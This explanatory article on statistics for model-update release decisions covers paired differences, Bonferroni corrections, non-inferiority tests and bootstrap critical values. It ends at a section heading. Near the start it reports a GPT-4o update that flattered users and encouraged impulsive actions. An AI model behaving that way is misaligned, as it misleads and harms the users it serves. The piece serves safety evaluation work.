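# Simultaneous confidence bounds for many safety benchmarks after a model update

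## What is being checked when a model is updated?

Companies that run large language models often replace them with new versions. Before each replacement, they compare the new version with the current one on dozens of tests of safety and ability. Every result contains some random error, because each test is a finite sample of the situations the developer cares about. For a single test, standard statistical methods give a confidence bound, which is a limit on how much worse the new version could really be. Across dozens of tests, some of these limits will probably be wrong. Simultaneous confidence bounds are instead calculated so that all the limits hold at once with a stated probability, commonly 95%.

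A failed update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT service, shows what such bounds can and can't do. OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

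*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update did well before launch in both offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because the test results were good, and later called this "the wrong call". It had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

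Better statistics would not have caught the flattery. A confidence bound limits the error in a measured quantity, so it cannot cover a behaviour that no benchmark measures. The A/B test may even have made things worse. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the flattery probably raised the approval figures, and testing ten times as many users would only have produced a more precise version of the same misleading figure. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes the same limit in its own release procedure, whose guarantee covers only the scores and subsets of cases that the developer specified in advance.

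The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. So when comparing the two versions, the developer has to test the finished update as a whole.

### Two versions, many benchmarks, one direction

The incumbent is the model version in use before the update, and the candidate is the updated version that may replace it. A benchmark is a collection of test cases, called items, with a rule for scoring each response. An item might be a request for help with fraud, which the model might pass by declining.

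A single model update can involve many benchmark comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts built to defeat a model's refusals), health advice, factual errors and many other topics. One table on misbehaviour in simulated workplaces reports eight rates under each of two set-ups, giving sixteen comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers most of the same families of tests, even though the October update it describes was incremental. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has sections on biological, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities.

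The developer has to run both the incumbent and the updated model on the same items and score them by the same rule, rather than reuse the incumbent's old scores. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

The scores also point in different directions. A high refusal rate on dangerous requests is good news, while a high score on a test of dangerous ability is bad news. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) has both kinds side by side. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested whether the model could help an agent evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. With biological safeguards removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, against 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With only the external classifiers switched off, an early variant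 refused 2.1% of these requests, where earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. Both numbers fell. The fall in ability made the model slightly safer, and the fall in refusals was the most serious finding of the assessment. (OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every request, and the configurations with full production safeguards had done so throughout.)

In every comparison below, a positive change means the model got worse. The change in ability is therefore −3.0 percentage points and the change in refusals is +97.9. Refusals of harmless requests need a separate benchmark, where more refusals count as worse, because a model that refused everything would otherwise look perfect.

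### The paired difference and its standard error

On a pass/fail benchmark, each item is scored 1 if the model version behaves badly and 0 if it behaves well. The paired difference is the candidate's score minus the incumbent's on the same item. It is +1 where only the candidate fails, −1 where only the incumbent fails, and 0 where the two agree. The mean of these differences is the estimated change on the benchmark. If 30 of 500 items got worse and 20 got better, the estimate is 10/500, a worsening of 2 percentage points.

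The estimand, the exact quantity that a confidence statement is about, is the average paired difference over the whole population of items that the benchmark represents. A regression is a true average above zero. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that people may have picked a benchmark's items by hand, but still models the items as independent random draws. Nearly all the arithmetic below needs this assumption.

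The standard error measures how far the estimate typically lands from the estimand. For any kind of score it is the standard deviation of the paired differences divided by the square root of the number of items. Pass/fail scores allow a shortcut. Call the share of items on which the two versions get different scores the flip rate, p, and call the true mean difference δ. The square of a paired difference is 1 on a flipped item and 0 on every other, so the average square is p, and the variance of a single difference is p − δ². With no true change δ is zero, and for n items

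variance of the mean difference = p / n.

The running example is an update checked on 40 benchmarks of 500 items each, with a flip rate of 10% on every benchmark. If there is no true change, the estimated change on each benchmark has a variance of 0.10/500 = 0.0002 and a standard error of 1.41 percentage points. A true change δ of 3 points barely alters this, since it lowers the variance of the difference on one item from 0.1000 to 0.0991.

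The standard error would be larger if the developer had used separate items for each version, or had used the same items but ignored the pairing. If both versions pass half the time, each score has a variance of 0.25, and the variance of the difference is 0.50 instead of 0.10. The standard error rises from 1.41 to 3.16 points, a factor of √5, and reducing it to 1.41 again would take 2,500 items per version. Zhang and colleagues justify pairing with the general formula, in which the variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance. Here the covariance is 0.20, because the versions mostly succeed and fail on the same items, so the variance of the difference is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. Pairing helps less when failures are rare. At a 5% failure rate and a 4% flip rate, it cuts the standard error by a factor of only about 1.5.

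Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 25,282 items with and without compression of its working memory. With compression, accuracy fell by 0.79 points, and 9.03% of items changed between correct and incorrect. Comparing the two runs item by item gives a standard error of 0.19 points, so the fall is more than four standard errors from zero. Treating the two accuracies as independent would have raised the standard error to about 0.44 points, and the same fall would have been under two standard errors from zero and easy to dismiss.

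A flip alone is not a sign of damage. When the same researchers reran the identical model with the identical command, 1.3% of scores changed, and moving it to different hardware or serving software changed up to 2.8%. Rounding errors alone can change a response. A regression shows up as an excess of flips in the bad direction. The 10% flip rate in the running example is typical of compressed models but may be low for an update that involves new training. A pruned and retrained Llama flipped on 21% of items, which would raise the standard error at 500 items to about 2 points.

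The standard error does not account for plain mistakes. In September 2026 OpenAI revised its health scores for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the evaluation, and no formula based on the item scores would have allowed for that.

### One bound, then forty

A confidence bound is the estimate plus or minus a critical value times the standard error. For a one-sided 95% bound, the critical value is 1.645, assuming the error follows a normal distribution. In the running example, 1.645 standard errors is 2.3 points, so a benchmark with an estimated worsening of 2 points has an upper bound of 4.3 and a lower bound of −0.3. The data are compatible with both no change and a worsening of 4 points.

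The 95% is the bound's coverage, a property of the procedure. If the developer repeated the whole evaluation many times with fresh items, 95% of the resulting upper bounds would lie above the true change. It does not mean that this particular candidate has a 95% probability of being fine, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly reject that reading of their own guarantee. Coverage for one benchmark considered alone is called pointwise coverage, and the bound is called a pointwise bound.

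A lower bound on the worsening that is above zero is evidence of a regression. OpenAI called a fall in GPT-6 Astra's score on hateful image requests not statistically significant, which in effect means the lower bound was not above zero. That result leaves open how large the worsening might be. Checking the lower bound therefore guards against false alarms (reporting a regression where there is none), but guarding against missed regressions requires a separate check.

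Suppose the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent on all 40 benchmarks, and the developer raises an alarm wherever the pointwise lower bound exceeds zero. Each benchmark has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so an update would produce two false alarms on average. If the 40 errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. A team that investigated every alarm would have to investigate most harmless updates, and after a few of them people would likely stop taking the alarms seriously.

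That 87% is the familywise error rate, the probability of at least one false claim among all the claims made together. The same trouble affects public rankings. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on a software library for comparing model evaluations, took nine models' published accuracies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of 14,042 questions, and tested all 36 pairs. After a correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant. One was the 0.8-point lead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o. An ordinary two-sample test on the same accuracies puts each of the three gaps below the 5% line when taken alone. (The item-by-item results were not public, so Chandrahas could not pair them. Pairing would probably have rescued some of the gaps, which is a good reason for a developer to keep a table of every item's score under both versions.)

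The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of claims. With 40 benchmarks and a permitted error of 5%, each bound is allowed a 5%/40 = 0.125% chance of being wrong. The probability that at least one bound is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 40 × 0.125% = 5%. This holds however the errors on different benchmarks are related, as long as each bound has its stated coverage.

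The Šidák correction assumes that the errors on the 40 benchmarks are independent. It sets each bound's error rate q so that 1 − (1 − q)⁴⁰ = 5%, which gives q = 0.128%, barely above Bonferroni's 0.125%. Šidák also keeps the familywise error rate for one-sided bounds at or below 5% if the errors are jointly normal with no negative correlations, while Bonferroni does so without either condition.

| Rule for 40 benchmarks | Error allowed on each | Critical value | Distance from estimate to bound | At least one false alarm, if independent |
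|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 5% | 1.645 | 2.3 points | 87% |
| Šidák | 0.128% | 3.016 | 4.3 points | 5.0% |
| Bonferroni | 0.125% | 3.023 | 4.3 points | 4.9% |

The fourth column shows how much less sensitive the Bonferroni rule is. With 50 flips out of 500 items, the pointwise rule raises an alarm at about 31 bad flips against 19 good ones, while the Bonferroni rule requires about 36 against 14. Reducing the Bonferroni distance to the pointwise rule's 2.3 points would take roughly 1,690 items per benchmark, more than three times as many.

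The Bonferroni bounds may be wider than necessary. If the errors on all 40 benchmarks were perfectly correlated, they would amount to one error, and the pointwise critical value of 1.645 would already hold the familywise error rate at 5%. Errors on real benchmarks fall somewhere between perfect correlation and independence, but Bonferroni uses 3.023 regardless. With a max-statistic, the largest standardised estimation error across all the benchmarks, the developer can set the critical value from the dependence in the data.

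## Should the check guard against false alarms or missed regressions?

The corrections described so far prevent false alarms by making it harder to conclude that the candidate got worse. For a developer deciding whether to release the candidate, the more serious mistake is usually a missed regression, which means passing a candidate that has worsened by more than the margin on at least one benchmark. The margin is the largest worsening on a benchmark that the developer declares tolerable before seeing the data. In the running example, the margin is 3 percentage points on each of the 40 benchmarks.

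A check that rarely raises false alarms can miss many harmful candidates, and correcting it for more benchmarks makes it miss more.

### Three release rules

The simplest rule is to release the candidate if its estimated worsening is no larger than the margin. This point-estimate rule does not account for random error. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) classifies the acceptance rules of AI systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts or answers. It lists six published systems that compare every category's score with the incumbent's in roughly this way, and finds no statistical guarantee for any of them.

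Under the no-detected-harm rule, the developer releases the update unless the lower confidence bound on its worsening is above the margin, which would be significant evidence of excessive harm.

The non-inferiority rule releases the candidate only if the upper confidence bound is at or below the margin, so the data have to rule out a worsening larger than the margin. The earlier benchmark had an estimated worsening of 2 points, with bounds of −0.3 and 4.3. With a 3-point margin, the point-estimate and no-detected-harm rules both pass the candidate, but the non-inferiority rule does not, because the upper bound is above 3.

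Zhang and colleagues give an example with a single metric, where the candidate is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The no-detected-harm rule adds 1.645 standard errors to the margin, so it accepts any estimated worsening up to 21.4 points. This limit is above the true worsening, and the rule releases the candidate with probability 0.558. The non-inferiority rule subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the margin, so it requires an estimated improvement of at least 11.4 points and releases the candidate with probability 0.00083.

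A standard error of 10 points is very large, but the same thing happens with the 500 items of the running example. The table gives the chance that the candidate passes a single benchmark.

| Rule, with a 3-point margin | No true change | 3 points worse | 6 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 98% | 50% | 1.5% |
| No detected harm | over 99.9% | 95% | 30% |
| No detected harm, with Bonferroni for 40 benchmarks | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 81% |
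| Non-inferiority | 68% | 5% | under 0.01% |

Under the no-detected-harm rule, a developer could get more updates approved by testing them on fewer items. With 50 items instead of 500, the candidate that is 6 points worse would pass 83% of the time, up from 30%. Under the non-inferiority rule, using fewer items would make approval harder, because even an unchanged candidate would pass only 17% of the time with 50 items.

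OpenAI's published comparisons use the language of the no-detected-harm rule. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol comparable to the previous production model, with "no statistically significant difference", on every category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. It added a separate safeguard for sexual content. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI wrote that regressions in most categories were not statistically significant. That card gives a score of 0.925 for extremist content, down from 1.000 for earlier models. Four new failures and no improvements on a 53-item test, for example, would produce that fall. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would be failures 1 time in 16, so the result would not be significant at the 5% level. The same data would also be compatible with a worsening of 16 percentage points.

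These phrases describe results, and OpenAI may well decide on releases in some other way. But a reader can easily take "no significant difference" to mean "no important difference". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns drug companies against this in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), noting that a test can miss an effect because the sample was too small.

### Why correcting for more benchmarks makes the check laxer

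Bonferroni's larger critical value lowers every lower bound. In the running example, the no-detected-harm rule without correction blocks the candidate when the estimated worsening on some benchmark exceeds about 5.3 points. The correction raises that threshold to about 7.3 points, which is why the candidate that is 6 points worse passes 81% of the time in the table instead of 30%. A developer who adds 39 benchmarks out of caution and then corrects for them is therefore less likely to detect a regression on the first one.

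Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 512 examples per slice, a predefined subset of cases that plays the role of a benchmark here. The harmful candidate was 2.2 points worse on one slice, just over the 2-point margin, and 8 points better on all the others. Over 20,000 trials, the corrected no-detected-harm rule released this candidate 92.7% of the time with one slice, 98.9% with eight and 99.7% with 32. The point-estimate rule released it about 41% of the time at each slice count. With 32 slices, a non-inferiority rule based on exact binomial probabilities released it 2.6% of the time.

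The harm in that simulation was only 0.2 points over the margin, and few people would worry about releasing such a candidate. So the 99.7% is not the rule's failure rate for serious harms. The 81% in the running example is more worrying because the worsening there is twice the developer's stated tolerance.

### Why the non-inferiority rule needs no correction

A single decision about the whole candidate doesn't need another Bonferroni correction, even though it uses 40 non-inferiority tests, each allowed a 5% chance of error. Berger (1980) proved this in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* for buyers inspecting manufactured goods. One example was upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, colour and fire resistance. The buyer tests each property separately at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test.

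The proof is short. Suppose the candidate is unacceptable. Then its true worsening is at or beyond the margin on at least one benchmark. Pick one such benchmark and call it b. The developer releases the candidate only if it passes all 40 tests, and passing all 40 includes passing the test on b. Therefore

P(passes all 40 tests) ≤ P(passes the test on b) ≤ 5%.

The argument holds for any number of benchmarks, however their errors are related. A mistake on any one of 40 benchmarks is enough to raise a false alarm, so the chances of error add up. A wrong release happens only if the bad benchmark passes and all the others pass too, and requiring the others to pass cannot make this more likely. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test because a candidate is unacceptable if it breaches any margin (a union) and is released only if it passes every test (an intersection).

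Berger valued the method partly because it doesn't require a model of how the properties vary together. Some of the fabric measurements were counts and others were continuous, and some were probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would have been very hard to write down. Benchmarks are at least as varied. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the exact non-inferiority rule released the harmful candidate between 2.8% and 2.9% of the time, whether the 32 slices shared none, half or all of their examples.

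Berger also showed why the developer can't allow each of the 40 tests an error above 5% and still keep the chance of a wrong release to 5%. With each test at 5%, that chance comes closest to 5% when one property just misses its standard and all the others are excellent. An update that improves most things and damages one fits this description. If the developer ran each test at 20%, such a candidate could get through up to 20% of the time.

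The proof assumes that each test is valid by itself and that the developer fixed the candidate, benchmarks and margins before seeing the data. Trying several candidates on the same items and releasing whichever passes breaks the second assumption.

The 5% does not limit the share of released candidates that are harmful. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation with 32 slices, the exact rule passed the harmful candidate 2.6% of the time and a safe one 23.9% of the time. If half of a developer's candidates were like the harmful one and half like the safe one, about one release in ten would be harmful. That share would fall if the rule passed more of the safe candidates.

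### The price in power

Power is the chance that an acceptable candidate passes. In the running example, a candidate with no true change passes one benchmark if its estimated worsening is below 3 − 2.3 = 0.7 points, which happens with probability 0.68. If the errors are independent, it passes all 40 with probability 0.68⁴⁰, or about one in four million. So at 500 items per benchmark, the non-inferiority rule would block practically every update, including harmless ones.

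For a 90% chance of passing all 40, the candidate needs a 99.74% chance on each, since 0.9974⁴⁰ is about 0.90. The corresponding normal quantile is 2.79. The distance between the true change and the margin must then cover 1.645 standard errors for safety and another 2.79 for power. With a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 0.03, this gives

n = 0.10 × ((1.645 + 2.79) / 0.03)² ≈ 2,190 items per benchmark.

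That is more than four times the 500 in the example, and 87,600 items in total. The independence assumption hardly matters here, because about 2,200 items would still guarantee 90% however the errors were related, by the same argument as for Bonferroni. The number of items needed per benchmark grows slowly with the number of benchmarks. A single benchmark would need about 950 items for 90% power, and 400 benchmarks would need about 2,900 each.

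The number of items needed depends heavily on the true change. A candidate that is 1 point worse on every benchmark is still acceptable under a 3-point margin, but it would need about 4,900 items per benchmark to have the same chance of passing. At 2 points worse, it would need nearly 20,000.

Zhang and colleagues saw the same loss of power in their simulation. When a candidate improved by 1 point on every slice and the margin was 2 points, the exact rule passed it 96% of the time with one slice, 69% with eight and 24% with 32. Increasing the sample from 512 to 2,048 examples per slice raised all three rates to 100%. Using the same 512 examples for all 32 slices also helped, raising the pass rate from 24% to 96%, because the errors then tended to coincide.

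Their test on real networks went less well. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, proposed updates, and required each of the ten digits to stay within 3 points of the incumbent. The test kept the incumbent in all ten release attempts, across two training methods. It had only 35 to 37 examples per digit and used Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of the scores but not their variance. With 36 examples, the upper bound was 41 points above the estimate. Reducing that gap to 3 points would take about 6,660 examples per digit. The normal approximation in the running example needs only about 300 items for the same width because it takes advantage of the low flip rate, but its 5% error rate is approximate, whereas Hoeffding's holds at any sample size.

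A developer with too few items could also widen the margin. At 500 items per benchmark, a margin of 6.3 points would give an unchanged candidate a 90% chance of passing all 40. But the margin should represent harm the developer can accept, and Zhang and colleagues advise setting it from what the scores mean in use, not from how uncertain the results are. Even 3 points may be far too wide on some benchmarks. If the incumbent complies with 1% of requests for help with a weapon, a 3-point worsening means four times as many successful requests. A margin of zero doesn't work either, because an unchanged candidate would pass each benchmark only 5% of the time, however large the sample. The developer would in effect be requiring proof of improvement on every benchmark. Hamm and Zhang also show that small tolerated losses can build up over many updates when the developer measures each margin against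 the latest version.

Zhang and colleagues' procedure keeps the incumbent if a candidate fails. This is a sensible default when the incumbent has been in use for months without serious trouble. It is harder to defend when the candidate fixes a known danger and fails only because an unrelated benchmark had too few items, since users then remain exposed to that danger. The developer can prepare for such cases by deciding in advance which benchmarks a candidate must pass before release and giving those the most items.

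### What drug and AI regulators ask for

Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. For some diseases, the FDA considers a drug effective only if it improves each of two or more outcomes, called co-primary endpoints. A migraine drug, for example, may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. FDA guidance requires no correction for multiple testing in this case, because the drug must succeed on every outcome. If success on any one of several outcomes would be enough, the company must correct for testing them all.

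The FDA also warns that requiring success on every outcome reduces power. If two independent outcomes each have 80% power, their joint power is 64%. The FDA rejects the suggestion to compensate by testing each outcome at 6% or 7% instead of 5%. It recommends a larger sample and advises companies to think carefully before using more than two co-primary endpoints. A model update checked on 40 benchmarks has far more outcomes than this advice was meant for, but the same logic applies, and so does the loss of power. A larger sample is easier for a developer to get, though, because test items are much cheaper than patients.

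In *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), the European drug agency, then called EMEA, took the same position on outcomes that must all succeed. It also wrote that when researchers run many tests just to flag possible risks, correcting them is "counterproductive for considerations of safety", for the reason already seen in the no-detected-harm rule. ICH E9, a 1998 international guideline that the FDA publishes, accepts corrections for safety tests but states that missed harms are usually the greater concern. For showing that a drug causes no unacceptable harm, it recommends confidence intervals over significance tests.

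For a model update, this suggests using pointwise lower bounds to decide which benchmarks to investigate and non-inferiority tests to decide whether to release it. The running example averages two false flags per harmless update. That is acceptable if a flag means that someone reads the 50 or so pairs of responses that flipped on that benchmark, but it would be too many if each flag stopped the release.

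The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, uses a similar comparison between models. It normally calls for independent external evaluations of the most advanced models. A developer can skip these for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks are already considered acceptable. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on tests of general and dangerous capabilities must be "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model.

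The word "all" makes this a joint requirement, so a developer could meet it with an intersection-union test and no correction for multiple comparisons. The code is less clear about which of the three release rules applies. A developer could read "within a negligible margin of error" as allowing any difference that is not statistically significant, which would be the no-detected-harm rule. However, the code also tells developers to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". That fits the non-inferiority rule better, because with such a margin, more uncertainty should make the exemption harder to get. The code doesn't specify a confidence level or the size of either margin.

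Under the strict reading, if "negligible" meant 1 point, 40 benchmarks with the running example's flip rate would each need almost 20,000 items to give an unchanged model a 90% chance of passing. The code describes these benchmarks as "light-weight", so its drafters probably had much smaller ones in mind. For the model's tendencies and safeguards, the code requires no benchmark comparison, only that the developer know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. That is closer to the no-detected-harm rule, although the instruction about a safety margin applies there too.

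### When the developer still needs simultaneous bounds

The intersection-union test supports one statement, that the candidate is within the margin on every benchmark. Developers often want to say more than that.

The developer may want to publish the bounds themselves. If the candidate passes and the developer reports 40 pointwise upper bounds, such as "at most 0.4 points worse on medical advice", two of them will be too low on average. The release decision remains sound, but readers can't rely on every bound in the table.

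A developer may also want to name the safe benchmarks after a candidate fails overall, such as the 30 it passed out of 40. The proof no longer applies, because it relied on a single bad benchmark being enough to fail the candidate. If 20 benchmarks were truly at the margin with independent errors, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed its 5% test and was wrongly named as safe. EMEA describes a way to avoid this without correction, by testing the benchmarks in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first failure. But with 500 items and no true change, the developer would get through only about two benchmarks on average before stopping.

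Some readers have their own margins. A hospital, for example, may tolerate only a 1-point worsening on medical advice and not care about image requests. It can run its own intersection-union test on the published pointwise bounds with the usual 5% risk, but only if it fixed its margins before seeing the results. Simultaneous bounds remain valid for any margins, including those a reader chooses after seeing the bounds.

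With Bonferroni's critical value of 3.023, a 90% chance of showing that an unchanged candidate is within 3 points on all 40 benchmarks would require about 3,760 items per benchmark, compared with 2,190 for the release decision alone. With 500 items per benchmark, the Bonferroni upper bound would fall below the 3-point margin on about 7 of the 40 benchmarks, compared with 27 for the pointwise bound.

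## How does a max-statistic give bounds that hold together?

A developer that has kept every item's score under both versions of the model can use the max-statistic to replace Bonferroni's critical value of 3.023 with one that reflects how the errors on the 40 benchmarks are related.

### Forty bounds, one condition

On any one benchmark, call the true change δ, the estimated change d and the standard error s. The upper bound is d + c·s, with the same critical value c on every benchmark. The bound holds if δ ≤ d + c·s. Subtracting d and dividing by s puts the condition in another form:

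(δ − d) / s ≤ c.

The left side is the standardised error, the number of standard errors by which the estimate understates the worsening. All 40 bounds hold exactly when all 40 standardised errors are at most c, which is the same as saying that the largest of them is at most c. Call that largest value M. Then

P(all 40 upper bounds hold) = P(M ≤ c).

For 95% coverage, c has to be the 95% quantile of M, the value that M would stay below in 95% of repeated evaluations.

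Suppose three benchmarks have estimated changes of 2.0, 0.4 and −1.0 points, each with a standard error of 1.41 points, and true changes of 0.5, 1.0 and 0 points. The standardised errors are −1.06, 0.42 and 0.71. The largest is 0.71, so all three upper bounds hold for any c of at least 0.71. The first benchmark's bound would hold even at c = 0, because its estimate overstated the worsening.

In a real evaluation the developer can't compute M because it doesn't know the true changes, but it only needs the distribution of M. That distribution depends on how far the estimates scatter around the true changes, and the developer can estimate this well from how much the paired differences vary around their own mean.

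For lower bounds, d − c·s, the relevant error is (d − δ)/s. Normal errors are symmetric, so the same c works for either direction. A developer that wants both limits on every benchmark needs to use the largest absolute error. Then 80 bounds can fail instead of 40, so the critical value rises, from 3.023 to 3.227 under Bonferroni.

*Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) gives the upper, lower and two-sided versions for rankings based on people's votes between pairs of answers. It finds how high or low a model could rank by computing simultaneous bounds on its differences from all its rivals. Qwen-Max ranked first of ten models on maths prompts, but the 95% interval for its rank ran from first to seventh.

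Dividing each error by its standard error keeps one noisy benchmark from widening the bounds on all the others. Suppose 39 benchmarks have 500 items each, and one has only 50 items and a standard error of 4.5 points. If the developer used the largest raw error instead, every bound would have the same width in points, and that width would have to be at least 7.4 points to cover the small benchmark alone. With standardised errors, only the small benchmark gets a wide bound.

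### Finding the critical value

If the errors are approximately jointly normal, each standardised error has mean 0 and variance 1, so the developer only needs to estimate the correlations between them. The correlation is zero for two benchmarks with separately drawn items, and for two benchmarks that score the same items it equals the correlation between their paired differences across items. The developer then draws many sets of 40 standard normal numbers with these correlations and records the largest number in each set. The critical value is the 95th percentile of the recorded numbers.

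*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form of this recipe, with 100,000 draws, to compute confidence intervals for language models' ranking scores. Using that many draws takes little compute and is worthwhile because it makes the critical value more precise. In the running example, with correlations of 0.5, the critical value would typically be off by about 0.05 with 1,000 draws and about 0.005 with 100,000.

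The **multiplier bootstrap** reaches the same result without a correlation matrix. The developer subtracts each benchmark's mean from its paired differences, multiplies the results by random numbers, and finds the largest standardised average. *Gaussian Approximations and Multiplier Bootstrap for Maxima of Sums* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2012) proved that this works under fairly mild conditions, even when there are far more benchmarks than items.

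```
D[i][b] = paired difference of item i on benchmark b
          (blank if benchmark b does not use item i)

for each benchmark b:
    n[b]    = number of items in b
    mean[b] = average of D[i][b] over those items
    se[b]   = standard deviation of D[i][b] / sqrt(n[b])

repeat 100,000 times:
    for each item i:
        draw e[i] from a normal distribution, mean 0, variance 1
    for each benchmark b:
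        w[b] = sum of e[i] * (D[i][b] - mean[b]) over items in b,
               divided by (n[b] * se[b])
    record the largest w[b]

c = 95th percentile of the recorded values
upper bound for b = mean[b] + c * se[b]
```

For a two-sided interval, the developer records the largest absolute value of w[b] instead.

Subtracting the mean removes the estimated change and leaves only the scatter. In the earlier benchmark with 30 items worse and 20 better out of 500, the mean is 0.02, so the paired differences of 1, −1 and 0 become 0.98, −1.02 and −0.02. Once the data are fixed, each w[b] is a weighted sum of normal numbers, so it is normal with variance 1, and any two of them have the correlation estimated from the data. The multiplier bootstrap with normal multipliers therefore simulates the same distribution as the Gaussian draws, and their results differ only because the random numbers differ.

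The line that draws e[i] is the easiest to get wrong. An item has to keep the same random number on every benchmark that uses it, because the shared number brings the correlation into the simulation. If a developer draws a fresh number for each benchmark, the correlation is lost and the bounds end up close to Bonferroni bounds. A worse mistake is to match unrelated benchmarks by row number, so that row 1 of a fraud test and row 1 of a health test share a random number. If both files happen to start with the items that got worse, the simulation will produce a strong but false correlation, and the bounds will be too narrow.

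Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, apply the multiplier bootstrap to a decision much like a model update. A model can generate several responses to each prompt and let a scoring model pick the best one. Generating more responses usually raises the score of the chosen response, but past some point it can lower the real quality. The researchers compare each possible number of responses with a single response, prompt by prompt, and compute simultaneous lower bounds on the improvements. They use more than one response only if at least one lower bound is above zero. With the model Qwen3.5-4B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the number with the best estimate. The bounds have to be simultaneous because the rule chooses the number of responses from the same data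 used to compute them.

The ordinary bootstrap draws 500 items at random from the 500 in the benchmark, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all of each item's paired differences together. The developer recomputes each benchmark's mean, subtracts the original mean, divides by the standard error and records the largest result, then repeats this many times. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that with enough items this gives the same answer as the multiplier version.

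Items often come in groups, such as several questions about one document or several rewordings of one request. The developer then has to resample whole groups, or give every item in a group the same multiplier. The standard error also has to account for the groups. If the 500 items were 100 requests in five wordings each, and all five wordings always flipped together, there would be 100 independent observations. The standard error would be 3.16 points instead of 1.41, which would affect the bounds more than any choice of critical value.

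If the update changed nothing, it is arbitrary which of the two responses to an item is labelled "candidate", and swapping the labels only reverses the sign of the paired difference. The developer flips a coin for each item and, on heads, swaps the labels for all of that item's benchmarks at once, then recomputes the 40 standardised changes. Repeating this many times shows how large the largest change gets by chance alone. Westfall and Young popularised permutation methods of this kind for multiple testing in a 1993 book.

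Label swapping can be exact, with no normal approximation. Romano and Wolf (2005) explain in *Exact and Approximate Stepdown Methods for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that the developer doesn't have to try every possible swap. It can run 999 random rounds and count the real data as one more. If 30 of the 999 rounds produce a maximum at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 31/1,000, or 3.1%. The error guarantee holds for any number of rounds, but more rounds make the result depend less on chance.

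Exactness requires that swapping the labels make no difference to the distribution of the data. On one pass/fail benchmark, no true change means that flips in the two directions are equally likely, so the requirement is met. Graded scores may not meet it, because a candidate could be slightly worse on many items and much better on a few, with an average change of zero, and the swapped data would then look different from the real data. When benchmarks share items, the whole pattern of flips across them must also be as likely as its reverse.

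The swaps imitate a world in which no benchmark changed. If the candidate did get worse on, say, five benchmarks, it isn't obvious that the swaps are still valid for the other 35. Westfall and Young addressed this with a condition called subset pivotality, which requires the joint behaviour of the 35 results to be the same whether or not the other five benchmarks changed. *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) states that under this condition the method controls the familywise error rate for any kind of dependence, and proves that the method is optimal in large samples. The condition can fail, for instance when the tests are about correlations between variables. For comparisons of two groups on many measures, Romano and Wolf show that exact control requires only the symmetry already described and that each test uses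 its own measure's data. The same reasoning applies to swaps within items.

Label swapping works better for alarms than for upper bounds because it can simulate a candidate that is no different from the incumbent but not one that is, say, exactly 3 points worse. The multiplier bootstrap, with one multiplier per item or per group of related items, is the more natural choice for bounds that a developer wants to compare with a margin.

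### What correlation is worth

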